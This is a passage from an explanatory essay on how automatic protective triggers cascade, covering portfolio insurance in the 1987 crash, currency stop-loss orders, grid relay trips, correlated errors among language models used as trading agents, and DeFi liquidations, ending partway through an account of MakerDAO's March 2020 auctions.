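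On Monday, when the Dow lost 22.6%, insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares. These sales were still a small fraction of what their formulas required. Other trading firms could tell that insurers had fallen behind, and some sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

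Insurers preferred futures because they were quicker and cheaper to sell than hundreds of different shares. As in the Flash Crash, arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, this time $1.7 billion of them. This arbitrage did damage by spreading the selling to the stock market, but its failure did more. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York exchange's order system made it unreliable, and many arbitrageurs withdrew. Without those buyers, futures fell far below the value of the shares. The low futures price scared off potential share buyers, and the Dow fell almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

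Futures ended the day 29% lower. If the fund in the example had been unable to trade during a fall of that size, it would have been left with 76.8, below its floor.

On Tuesday, the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading from 12:15 to 1:05 p.m., which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in about 45 minutes. When futures reopened, insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This was close to an experiment, but not a clean one, because companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares at around the same time, and the suspension also hid the discouraging futures price.

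### How much of the fall insurance caused

Many economists thought the insurers had sold far too little to cause a crash. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the US stock market's value on 19 October. Studies of individual companies suggested that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers their price by at most 1%. On that basis, the $13.75 billion that insurers sold over four days, or 0.63% of the market, should have lowered prices by at most 0.63%.

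In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) argue that estimates from single shares don't carry over in this way. They measure time by trading activity and calculate that it passes about 225 times faster in the market as a whole than in a less liquid share. By this measure, selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders from 2001 to 2005, gives a fall of about 17% for the insurers' sales, compared with the actual fall of 32%.

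The two views imply very different gains. If a 10% fall required $12 billion of sales, each 1% fall required $1.2 billion. On the conventional estimate, those sales would lower prices by about another 0.05%, a harmless gain of 0.05. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, they would lower prices by about 1.5%, and a gain of 1.5 means a runaway fall. By Friday the insurers had made less than a third of the required sales, which would put the actual gain below 0.5, but they still had the rest to make going into Monday.

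Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula has a mixed record. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when the market fell 25%, and 0.6% for the Flash Crash, when it fell about 5%. They suggest that the speed of selling explains some of the difference. Kyle was also on the staff of the 1988 task force, so he was already involved in the dispute. Still, the conventional estimate for 1987 is too small by a factor of about 50, and it was hard to find news big enough to explain the rest of the fall. Portfolio insurance probably caused a large part of the fall, but not all.

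Secrecy may have made things worse, because buyers couldn't tell forced sales from sales by people with bad news. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an investment firm's article, Gennotte and Leland calculated in 1990 that insured assets worth 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody else knew of the insurers' plans.

### Stop-loss orders in currency markets

The stop orders that Stop Logic guards against are a simpler form of protection. In currency markets, where traders call them stop-loss orders, they can also buy once the price rises to a chosen level. A take-profit order instead sells after a rise or buys after a fall, so it pushes against the price movement.

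*Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) uses data on 9,655 stop-loss and take-profit orders from one large bank. Almost 10% of them had trigger prices ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen to the dollar. Take-profit orders clustered at these round numbers, while the stop-loss orders that the bank executed tended to be just past them. Of the executed stop-loss orders to buy, 14.3% had prices ending in 01 to 10, compared with 6.9% ending in 90 to 99. A price that rises to 123.00 therefore tends to trigger take-profit orders to sell and, if it keeps rising, stop-loss orders to buy just above that level.

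Osler then compared price movements at round numbers and at arbitrary ones, using minute-by-minute quotes for three currency pairs from 1996 to 1998. The dollar-mark rate moved an average of 0.061% in the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary one. It moved faster after round numbers in 51 of the 58 ten-day periods. The effect lasted at least two hours in every currency pair, while the tendency to turn back at take-profit levels faded within half an hour. One would expect this pattern if some stop-loss orders set off others.

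The average effect is small, partly because most crossings don't start a cascade. Very large stop-loss orders are a bigger worry. Of those worth $50 million or more, 62% by value were within ten points of a price ending in 00, compared with 28% of very large take-profit orders.

Osler's price data can't prove what caused the faster moves, and they come from an earlier period than the orders. She considered central bank trading as an alternative explanation and judged it unlikely. She also stresses that many sudden currency moves are unrelated to stop-loss orders.

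### How one trigger reaches the next

Suppose ten agents each own some of an asset that trades at 100. The first has a stop-loss trigger at 99, the second at 98, and so on down to the tenth at 90. Each agent's sale lowers the price by 1. If a little bad news takes the price to 99, the first agent sells, which lowers it to 98, so the second sells. This continues until all ten have sold and the price is 89.

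If each sale lowered the price by only 0.8, the first would take it to 98.2 and the chain would stop there. The chain continues only if a sale moves the price far enough to reach the next trigger. A wider gap between triggers can therefore stop it. For example, if the agent with the trigger at 95 drops out, the price stops at 95 even when each sale lowers it by 1.

Forced sales of collateral in cryptocurrency lending can form the same chain, as can stop-loss rules in simulated markets of LLM agents.

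### Protective trips in power grids

In a power grid, a relay measures conditions on a line or at a generator and disconnects, or trips, the equipment when the readings look dangerous. The power then takes another path. Suppose four equal lines carry 300 megawatts between them, and each trips above 120. With one line out, the other three carry 100 each and stay connected. With two out, the remaining two would carry 150 each, so both trip.

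Protective relays helped spread the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Several lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and disconnected, which loaded the others more heavily. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected the important Sammis–Star line, although it had no short circuit. This type of relay divides voltage by current and disconnects the line when the ratio is low, as it is during a short circuit. Heavy load and low voltage also produced a low ratio that afternoon. Within about eight minutes, relays had disconnected hundreds of lines and generators across the region.

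In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, by contrast, voltage was too high. Many power plants hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects to protect itself, voltage rises for the plants that remain connected.

In March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final official investigation of the Iberian blackout. It found that several factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, together led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of disconnecting generators. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, voltage swings first caused widespread shutdowns, particularly of solar and wind plants, and a cascade of overvoltage trips followed. Briefing slides from ENTSO-E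 (2026) list a loss of 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57 p.m. at the start of the final sequence, equal to only 1.4% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost. The whole cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

Some triggers could act even while the voltage on the transmission lines was acceptable. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes manufacturers' data showing that many small solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, tripped on high voltage. An operator looking only at the transmission lines would have missed these trips.

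### Ride-through rules

A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected through a brief disturbance. Grid operators write the rule as a set of voltages and times. US rules for wind farms have required them to stay connected for up to 0.15 seconds when a nearby short circuit takes the voltage to zero. This gives a relay time to disconnect the faulty line, so the wind farm is still connected and can supply power when the voltage recovers.

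That rule would not have helped Spain, where plants needed to ride through high voltage. High voltage is harder on owners because it can destroy equipment, and a large transformer may take many months to replace. A ride-through rule therefore needs a limit above which plants may still trip. Owners pay for sturdier equipment and accept some extra wear.

### What each repair costs the protected party

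The fund in the first example shows what an owner gives up by selling less. After the 10% fall, it has 72 in shares and 20 in cash. The table shows its final wealth if it sells the full 24, half of that, or nothing, and then makes no further trades.

| Response | Shares return to their old price | Shares fall another 10% | Shares fall another 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 24 | 97.3 | 87.2 | 80 |
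| Sell 12 | 98.7 | 86 | 77 |
| Sell nothing | 100 | 84.8 | 74 |

Selling nothing costs the fund 6 in the worst case and takes it below its floor, but leaves it 2.7 better off in a recovery. Selling only part of the amount gives results in between. The fund could also use a multiple of two from the start, which would cut the sale from 24 to 4, but it would then hold only 40 in shares and earn half as much when prices rise.

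The first row assumes that the fund can sell at the current price. If every fund tries to sell at once, none will get that price, so the full rule protects each fund less than shown in the table. Even so, each fund has the same reason to sell early as in a market run. This incentive makes voluntary restraint unlikely to last, and it is why grid operators make ride-through a condition of connection.

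If the thresholds are spread out, every owner keeps some protection, but some owners keep more than others. If ten funds sell at falls of between 6% and 15% instead of all at 10%, the first will often sell during ordinary dips and the last will get the lowest prices. The operator could rotate the order every month. From 2012, Germany required owners of solar plants to change their settings so that the plants would disconnect from the grid at different frequencies. Many had inverters that disconnected when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which on a sunny day could have removed more power than the roughly 3,000 megawatts that continental Europe keeps in fast reserve.

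A trading version of ride-through would make an agent wait, say, 30 minutes and sell only if the price were still below its trigger. In the Flash Crash, most such agents would have avoided selling near the bottom. In October 1987, when prices fell for days, they would have sold later and at lower prices.

Stopping instead of selling works only if the agent's inaction leaves the system as it was. A seller that stops adds no pressure, but a generator or market maker that stops takes away something others depend on. In 1987, automatic features shut down small-order trading in many NASDAQ shares to protect market makers when their quoted prices no longer made sense. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, this and similar systems could not trade the 50 largest shares for an average of 43% of the Monday and 53% of the Tuesday. For participants whose supply others depend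 on, the safer default is to keep supplying a smaller amount.

### Auditing the triggers

An operator can look for dangerous combinations before a crisis.

1. List every rule that acts automatically. Record what it measures and where, the trigger level, the size of the action and how fast it happens. Include rules that only switch something off.
2. Note whether each action pushes the measurement towards the next trigger or away from it. A stop-loss sale pushes towards it, and a take-profit purchase pushes away.
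3. Add up everything that would act at each level.
4. Estimate how much the system can absorb on a bad day.
5. Start with a shock, apply the actions it triggers, and keep going until nothing new triggers. Repeat with larger shocks and with half the capacity to absorb them.

Suppose a market trades at 100, and $10 million of sales normally lowers the price by 1. The operator finds these triggers, with invented figures:

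| Trigger price | Automatic sales |
|---|---|
| 95 | $20 million |
| 92 | $40 million |
| 90 | $30 million |
| 85 | $60 million |

If bad news takes the price from 100 to 95, the first group sells, the price drops to 93 and no other group sells. If the news takes it to 92, the first two groups sell $60 million and push it to 86. That triggers the third group, whose sales take the price to 83 and trigger the fourth, and the price ends at 77. Increasing the initial drop from 5 to 8 therefore increases the total fall from 7 to 23.

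With half the usual buyers, even the smaller shock, of 5 points, triggers every agent, and the price ends at 65. An audit based on an ordinary day would have rated the market safe against that shock.

The operator can now test repairs. If the group at 92 sold only $10 million, the larger shock would end at 86 under normal conditions, just above the biggest cluster of sales, at 85. That margin is very small, so the operator should also spread out the triggers at 85.

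Step 4 is the most uncertain. The two estimates for 1987 differ by a factor of about 27, and an operator with estimates that far apart should check the result with both. But a rough comparison can be enough to give a clear warning, as in 1987. Other buyers existed, but on the Friday before the crash, insurers were at least $8 billion behind on their sales, while the New York exchange's designated market makers could buy no more than an estimated $3 billion.

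Getting the list of rules can also be difficult. Currency dealers see only their own customers' stop-loss orders. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators had trouble obtaining good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, and still lacked some of it when they wrote their first report. A platform can avoid this by requiring agents to register their triggers before connecting.

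Publishing the results can warn buyers that forced sales are coming, which makes them less likely to mistake the sales for bad news. But it can also help traders exploit those sales. In 1987, the trading firms that anticipated the insurers' sales sold ahead of them. Currency traders call it "running the stops" when someone pushes a price on purpose to set off other people's orders. Publishing totals for broad price ranges, without exact triggers or names, seems a reasonable compromise.

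The operator must also repeat the audit as agents join or change their rules. Insured assets grew so quickly in 1987 that a count from January would have missed more than three quarters of October's total.

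## Keeping agents different from one another

The portfolio insurers of 1987 followed similar formulas, so the same fall in prices required all of them to sell. When every agent reacts the same way, there are no buyers to absorb the sales, and the market loses the feedback that would have slowed the fall. Random delays don't help much here, because they spread the sales over time without turning any of them into purchases.

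In *Liquidity Black Holes*, Persaud (2002) imagines a bond market with two traders. Whenever one wants to buy, the other wants to sell, so neither moves the price. One of them then joins a market of 10,000 traders who all want to buy and sell at the same times he does. This market is far bigger, but the price has to fall a long way before a seller can find a buyer.

### Counting independent agents

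Correlation, written r, describes how closely two agents' decisions move together. It is 1 if they always act alike, 0 if their actions are unrelated and −1 if they always do the opposite. Suppose N agents' decisions all vary equally, with variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is r. The variance of their average decision is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

For M independent agents it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

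M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For illustration, ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 count as about 1.4 independent agents, and a hundred with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 4.8. The 500 agents in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.1, count as about 10.

The formula comes from survey statistics, and researchers now apply it to groups of language models, as in *PACE* (2026). *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents join. At a correlation of 0.2, a million agents count as fewer than five. Persaud's 10,000 identical traders count as one. Anish and Ishan have a correlation of −1, which makes the denominator zero. Their trades cancel completely, and no number of independent traders could do as well.

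The effective number describes typical swings and depends on when the operator measures r. If a hundred agents have a correlation of 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.8 in a crash, their effective number drops from 4.8 to 1.2 when the market needs buyers.

### How safety rules make firms alike

Rules meant to make each firm safer can raise the correlation between firms. The classic argument concerns Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital (its own funds) a bank must have to absorb losses. The proposed rules encouraged banks to measure risk by value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on, for example, only one day in a hundred.

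Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares whose price has a daily volatility of 1%. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the bank's value at risk is 2.33 times 1% of $100 million, or $2.33 million. Suppose its limit is also $2.33 million. If prices fall and volatility doubles to 2%, the bank has to sell half its shares to get back under the limit. If every bank does the same, their sales push prices down further and may raise volatility to 2.5%. Each bank can then hold only $40 million and has to sell another $10 million.

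Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, object that value-at-risk models treat market risk like the weather, which a forecast cannot change. In calm times this error is fairly harmless, because different firms' trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, firms with similar risk models sell together and create some of the volatility they are trying to escape. Value-at-risk limits also restrain the firms that would normally buy. In simulations the paper cites, prices and liquidity were lower with these limits, and some markets could break down when they would otherwise have kept working.

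Persaud made much the same case about herding and risk management that responds to market prices in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000). The Warwick Commission's *Macro-Prudential and Micro-Prudential Regulation* adds that the damage grows when the rules spread from banks to insurers and investment funds. An insurer that won't need its money for 20 years could buy what the banks are selling and wait, but under the banks' rules it becomes another seller.

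The historical evidence is less direct than the theory. Daníelsson and colleagues point to October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. Banks, hedge funds and companies had all borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and all tried to exit the trade at the same time. The episode shows that similarity is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much similarity comes from regulation, because a popular and profitable trade had made these investors alike whether or not regulation contributed.

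### When the safest choice for each bank is riskier for the system

Firms can also become alike by spreading their risks sensibly. Suppose that each year every asset has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 50%, independently of the others. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its investments. The table compares four ways for two banks to invest, with each bank dividing its money equally among the assets it holds.

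| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each, not the same one | 10% | 1% |
| The same two assets | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Two assets each, none in common | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| The same four assets | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If only two assets exist, each bank is safer holding both, but when both banks do this, they are nearly five times as likely to fail together. Sharing both assets is still better if a double failure costs twice as much as a single failure, but the banks should specialise if it costs more than five times as much, perhaps because nobody is left to take over the failed banks' loans. Neither bank has a reason to specialise on its own, since doing so more than doubles its chance of failure.

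With four assets, the banks can diversify and still differ. But each would be safer still with all four, so the conflict remains.

Using a formal model in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) concludes that diversification lowers each institution's chance of failure but makes systemic crises more likely. If those crises bring extra costs, the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low. In *The homogenization of the financial system and financial crises* (2008), Wagner found that banks that grow alike have weaker incentives to supply liquidity and stronger incentives to take risks. Wagner also identified a benefit of homogenization, since similar banks have less need to share risks with one another.

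### What common standards are good for

Uniform rules also remove bad practice. Older bank rules sorted assets into a few fixed risk categories. Persaud explains that regulators moved away from them because banks could design high-risk products that fitted low-risk categories, and because the categories did not keep up with new products. Those rules were cruder than value at risk, but a rise in volatility did not by itself force every bank to sell. Daníelsson and colleagues stress that they object to particular risk measures, not to regulation itself.

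Standards also make comparison possible. In the Warwick Commission's chapter, Persaud recommends standard definitions for credit ratings so that investors can compare the agencies that issue them.

The two sides are easier to reconcile when rules are judged by what they make firms do in a falling market. If every broker had to compare the shares it had bought with the shares its customers wanted, as Knight Capital failed to do, brokers would become more alike without selling at the same moment. A common rule to sell when volatility doubles would make them sell together. So an operator can reasonably standardise the checks that catch mistakes and let the rules that respond to prices vary.

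Daníelsson and colleagues favour banks disclosing their positions to the regulator, but they are wary of the regulator publishing the totals. Better information may prevent some crises, but banks that all look at the same figures may act more alike in the crises that still happen. Publishing the totals from a trigger audit has the same drawback.

### How alike language models are

LLM agents can be alike even when they run on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

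Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition may therefore not produce variety, since customers will probably choose the most accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers using models drawn at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Five or six independent employers would have left about as many applicants without an interview as these 20 did. Some of the agreement between employers must be legitimate, because a strong applicant should appeal to many of them.

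Later studies have found similar patterns on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong. Some of the evidence that they shared particular wrong answers was not statistically significant.

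Running one model many times gives even less variety. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. By the formula, ten such answers are equivalent to 1.0 to 1.7 independent answers.

These studies measure answers to questions and ratings of résumés, not trades. Two models might make the same mistakes about law and still trade differently, or the reverse. Agreement on wrong answers is also not the same as r, so an operator can't put the 60% from Helm into the formula. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that different brands of model will act independently.

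### Capping each supplier's share

The most direct remedy is to limit how many agents may run any one supplier's model. Suppose 100 agents trade equal amounts, with a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.2 between agents on different models.

| Models in use | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|
| One model for all 100 | 1.5 |
| Two models, with 80 and 20 agents | 1.9 |
| Two models, with 50 agents each | 2.3 |
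| Five models, with 20 agents each | 3.3 |
| A different model for each agent | 4.8 |

A 20% cap more than doubles the effective number, but that number cannot exceed 4.8 even with a hundred models, because the models are similar.

The operator would have to measure each model's share of trading or positions, since one large customer can matter more than 50 small ones. A supplier could comply in name only by selling the same model under several brands or making minor changes to it. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, shows that if models in one family make nearly the same errors, the whole family counts as little more than one vote.

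Company names are a poor guide to such families. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A behavioural test can catch such cases. The one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. If at least one model is wrong on 40 questions in total, and both give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, the score is 30%. For trading agents, the operator could replay past sell-offs and count how often two models sell in the same minute.

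### Charging for common exposure

A regulator could instead require more capital from firms whose investments resemble everyone else's. One simple measure is overlap, the share of a firm's portfolio that matches the market average. If a fund has 70% in shares and 30% in bonds, and the market average is 50% of each, the overlap is 50 + 30 = 80%. León, Liu and Renneboog (2023), in *Banking Stability*, consider differences in business focus, capital structure and sources of funding as well as in assets. Two banks with different loans may still have to sell assets at the same time if both depend on the same overnight lenders.

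Firms could lower their score by switching to a different fund that tracks the same index, or by selling just before the reporting date and buying back afterwards. The regulator can respond by grouping assets whose prices tend to fall together and by checking holdings on random days.

The timing of the charge matters more than the exact measure it uses. If the charge rises in a crash because everyone's assets are falling together, firms will have to sell to meet it, and the rule will recreate the problem with value at risk. The Warwick Commission describes a proposal by Goodhart and Persaud that raises capital requirements in good times, before a crash, though it targets fast growth, not similarity. A bank's capital requirement rises by 0.33 percentage points for each 1% that its assets grow beyond a normal allowance. A bank whose assets grew 21% beyond the allowance would need 15% capital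 instead of 8%. A charge for common exposure could build up in the same way. Wagner's 2008 paper implies that regulators should not give banks a discount for diversifying.

### Varying objectives, horizons and methods

Agents with different purposes have better reasons to disagree. When prices fall, an agent that needs cash tomorrow may sell, while one that can wait ten years may see an opportunity to buy. The Warwick Commission argues that the financial system is safer when each risk sits with someone able to bear it, such as hard-to-sell assets with investors who will not need their money soon.

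An owner can write a ten-year horizon into an agent's instructions, but the agent may still sell within a minute of bad news. The operator should measure how long agents hold assets and what they do when prices fall. The operator can first test different instructions in a simulated market. The horizon also has to match the owner's finances, because an agent trading with money borrowed overnight will have to sell when the lender wants the money back, even if its instructions are to hold for ten years.

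A regulator could also approve several methods of measuring risk, so that one rise in volatility does not push every firm over its limit. It would need to know what share of the market uses each method and whether the methods trigger sales on the same days. Three different methods may do so if they all use the same five days of prices. If firms could choose, most would probably pick the most lenient method. Assigning methods at random would prevent this, though a firm could fairly complain that a competitor had been given an easier one.

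Firms can also design products around a method once they know it. In the Warwick Commission's chapter, Persaud argues that rules requiring rating agencies to disclose their methods helped banks build complex products to get the highest possible rating. Of the products rated BBB, only 58% kept that rating throughout 2008, compared with 88% of ordinary single borrowers.

A cap combined with a behavioural test seems the most practical of these remedies for a platform, because it can see which agents sell together. Capital charges need a regulator with access to firms' whole balance sheets. Any of these remedies could make individual agents worse if it forces owners to use less accurate models, so an operator should weigh the lost accuracy on ordinary days against the extra buyers it expects in a crisis.

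### What regulators have done about shared models

Financial authorities have mostly been watching the problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported a survey with 28 responses in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A large majority of respondents collected data on AI use, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together.

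In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) writes that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. Breeden adds that this work could explore building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The letter includes no requirement that firms use different models, so Britain seems to have had no mandate for model diversity in April 2026.

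The closest British power covers critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury had not designated any by the time of Breeden's letter, but Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a minister expected the first decisions that year. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that AI practitioners and officials at a June workshop discussed how shared technology could create common points of failure.

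The regime deals with failed or disrupted services, so designation would help if a model used by 50 trading firms stopped working. If the model kept working perfectly and led all 50 firms to sell in the same minute, the supplier would have no disruption to fix.

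## Damping liquidations in decentralized finance

Decentralized finance (DeFi) provides loans and trading through smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and follow published rules without a bank. These programs run on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers maintain together. Trading firms that use the same model might still react differently to a fall in prices, but DeFi borrowers can't, because one program applies the same selling rule to all of them.

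*DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) reports that Aave, the largest DeFi lender, held about $34 billion in July 2025. Its borrowers are anonymous, so nobody can check their credit or take them to court. Each one has to deposit collateral worth more than the loan. A service called a price oracle reports the collateral's market price to the lending contract. If the collateral's value falls too far, anyone may repay some of the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and most liquidators use bots.

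### From one loan to the next

Suppose a borrower deposits $150,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrows $100,000 in a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. With a liquidation threshold of 80%, the contract counts only 80% of the collateral's value. Aave divides this by the debt to get the loan's health factor:

150,000 × 0.8 / 100,000 = 1.2.

Liquidators can act once the health factor drops below 1. This happens when the ether is worth less than $125,000, a fall of 16.7%.

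A liquidator might then repay $50,000 and, with a 5% bonus, receive ether worth $52,500. The borrower has lost $2,500 but now has $72,500 of ether against a debt of $50,000. The health factor rises to 1.16, and the price would have to fall another 13.8% to trigger a second liquidation.

The liquidator does not need $50,000 of its own, because a flash loan provides any available sum without collateral if the liquidator repays it within the same transaction. Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets*, describe one bot's liquidation of a loan in May 2022. The bot repaid about $39,330 of debt, received 22.80 ether, sold 21.50 of it to recover what it had paid, and kept 1.30. After a fee of 0.85 ether, it had earned about $880. It liquidated 42 other loans the same day.

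Selling the ether lowers its price, which can push another loan below its threshold, much as one stop-loss order can trigger another. Suppose each 1% fall exposes $8 million of debt to liquidation, and each $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. If liquidators repay all $8 million and sell enough ether to cover it, each 1% fall causes a further 0.8% fall. The gain is therefore 0.8, and a 2% shock grows to a total fall of 10%. If they may repay only half of each debt, the gain is 0.4 and the total fall is about 3.3%.

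Real liquidations move prices, though it is less clear how far. Lehar and Parlour studied 42,324 liquidations on Aave and Compound up to May 2022, in a paper still marked preliminary. Prices fell first on the exchange where liquidators sold and then on others, and part of the fall was permanent. Chiu and Danisman, using Aave data from 2023 to 2025, found only limited effects on the wider market. Both results could be right, because the ten largest waves made up about 80% of the value liquidated in the later study, and averages over thousands of ordinary liquidations are a poor guide to the feedback gain in the worst hour.

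### Why an exchange-style halt is hard to arrange

When an exchange halts trading, everyone on it waits for a new price. DeFi has no common operator who could impose such a halt. Ether trades on many exchanges and serves as collateral in many contracts. Lehar and Parlour point out in conference slides that no regulator can supply circuit breakers or a lender of last resort.

If only one lending contract pauses, prices keep moving on other markets. Suppose the contract stops all activity for an hour when the ether in the example is worth $126,000. The borrower wants to add collateral but can't, and ether falls another 25% elsewhere. When the contract reopens, the ether is worth $94,500 against a debt of $100,000. The lenders are short by $5,500, and the borrower has no financial reason to repay.

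Contracts also depend on one another. Aave gives depositors tokens that they can normally redeem at any time, and other contracts may hold those tokens. If Aave pauses, those contracts cannot redeem them. A liquidator may need one contract for a flash loan and another to sell the collateral, so a pause in either can block liquidations at a lender that is working normally.

DeFi therefore relies on narrower dampers. They differ in who can set them off and who pays for them.

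| Damper | Who or what triggers it | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial liquidation | The contract, when a liquidator acts | Lenders, if the price keeps falling |
| Auction of collateral | Anyone who reports an unsafe loan | Borrowers, then whoever covers the lender's losses, if bidders are scarce |
| Delayed or averaged price | Nobody, since it always applies | Lenders |
| Borrowing cap | Holders of the lender's governance token, by vote | Borrowers, who get smaller loans |
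| Grace period after an outage | The contract, on a signal that the network is back | Lenders |
| Withdrawal rate limit | Anyone who withdraws enough | Everyone else who wants to withdraw |
| Guardian pause | A few people with special keys | Users who need to act, and lenders if collateral loses value |
| Auto-deleveraging | The exchange's own program | Traders with profitable positions |

### Smaller sales and smaller loans

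Aave normally lets a liquidator repay only half of a debt while the health factor is between 0.95 and 1, and all of it below 0.95. In the example, the health factor falls below 0.95 once the ether is worth less than $118,750, which is 5% below the first trigger. The cap can halve the feedback loop's gain when the price falls slowly, but it does nothing if the price falls through the whole range between one oracle update and the next. The rule suits lenders, who most need quick repayment when the price falls fast, but it removes the damping when the feedback loop is likely to be strongest.

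Thin markets can force liquidators to sell in pieces anyway. The Block's *The Liquidation Buffer*, an article about a commercial tool for borrowers, describes a loan that ran into trouble on 5 February 2026, backed by 355,093 of Aave's own tokens worth about $28.4 million. Exchanges could not absorb sales of the usual size, so liquidators took $500,000 to $1.5 million at a time until the trading firm Wintermute cleared the last $10.1 million at once. The smaller liquidations spread out the sales but left the lenders exposed in the meantime.

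Borrowing caps act earlier, by limiting how much debt there is to liquidate. Many borrowers use their loan to buy more ether, deposit that as collateral and borrow again. If a contract lends up to 80% of the collateral's value, repeating this can turn $100 into

100 / (1 − 0.8) = $500 of ether.

At a liquidation threshold of 95%, the limit is $2,000. *The Structural Shift in DeFi Lending* reports thresholds above 95% for closely linked tokens, such as ether and tokens that represent interest-earning ether. At such thresholds, a small price change can make many loans eligible for liquidation. Even in 2020, Perez, Werner and colleagues found in *Liquidations* that a 3% price change could expose more than $10 million of Compound's loans to liquidation.

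Tightening the rules can cause liquidations. Lowering the threshold in the example from 80% to 75% would raise the trigger from $125,000 to $133,333, so a borrower with $130,000 of ether would face liquidation even though the price had not moved. *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return* (Thompson, 2026) describes a plan to reset Aave's loan limits and liquidation thresholds for ether and bitcoin using a year of data up to August 2026. The plan could cause such liquidations if it lowers the thresholds. Applying stricter thresholds only to new loans, or lowering them in small steps with notice, would avoid a sudden wave of sales.

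### MakerDAO's failed auctions

MakerDAO, which issued the stablecoin Dai, sold borrowers' collateral by auction instead of at a fixed discount. In March 2020, its auctions started with low bids that other bidders could then beat. Bidders had to pay in Dai, which stayed locked until someone outbid them or the auction ended. An auction could end after ten minutes without a higher bid.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost over half its value and the Ethereum network became badly congested. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 borrowers, with only four bidders running bots. The bot belonging to MakerDAO's own foundation had technical problems, and another bidder ran out of Dai for several hours. The other two began bidding almost nothing and won because nobody outbid them. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take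 Blame for Black Thursday Losses*, an opinion piece, cites researchers who counted 1,462 sales for nothing out of 3,994, at a cost of $8.3 million.

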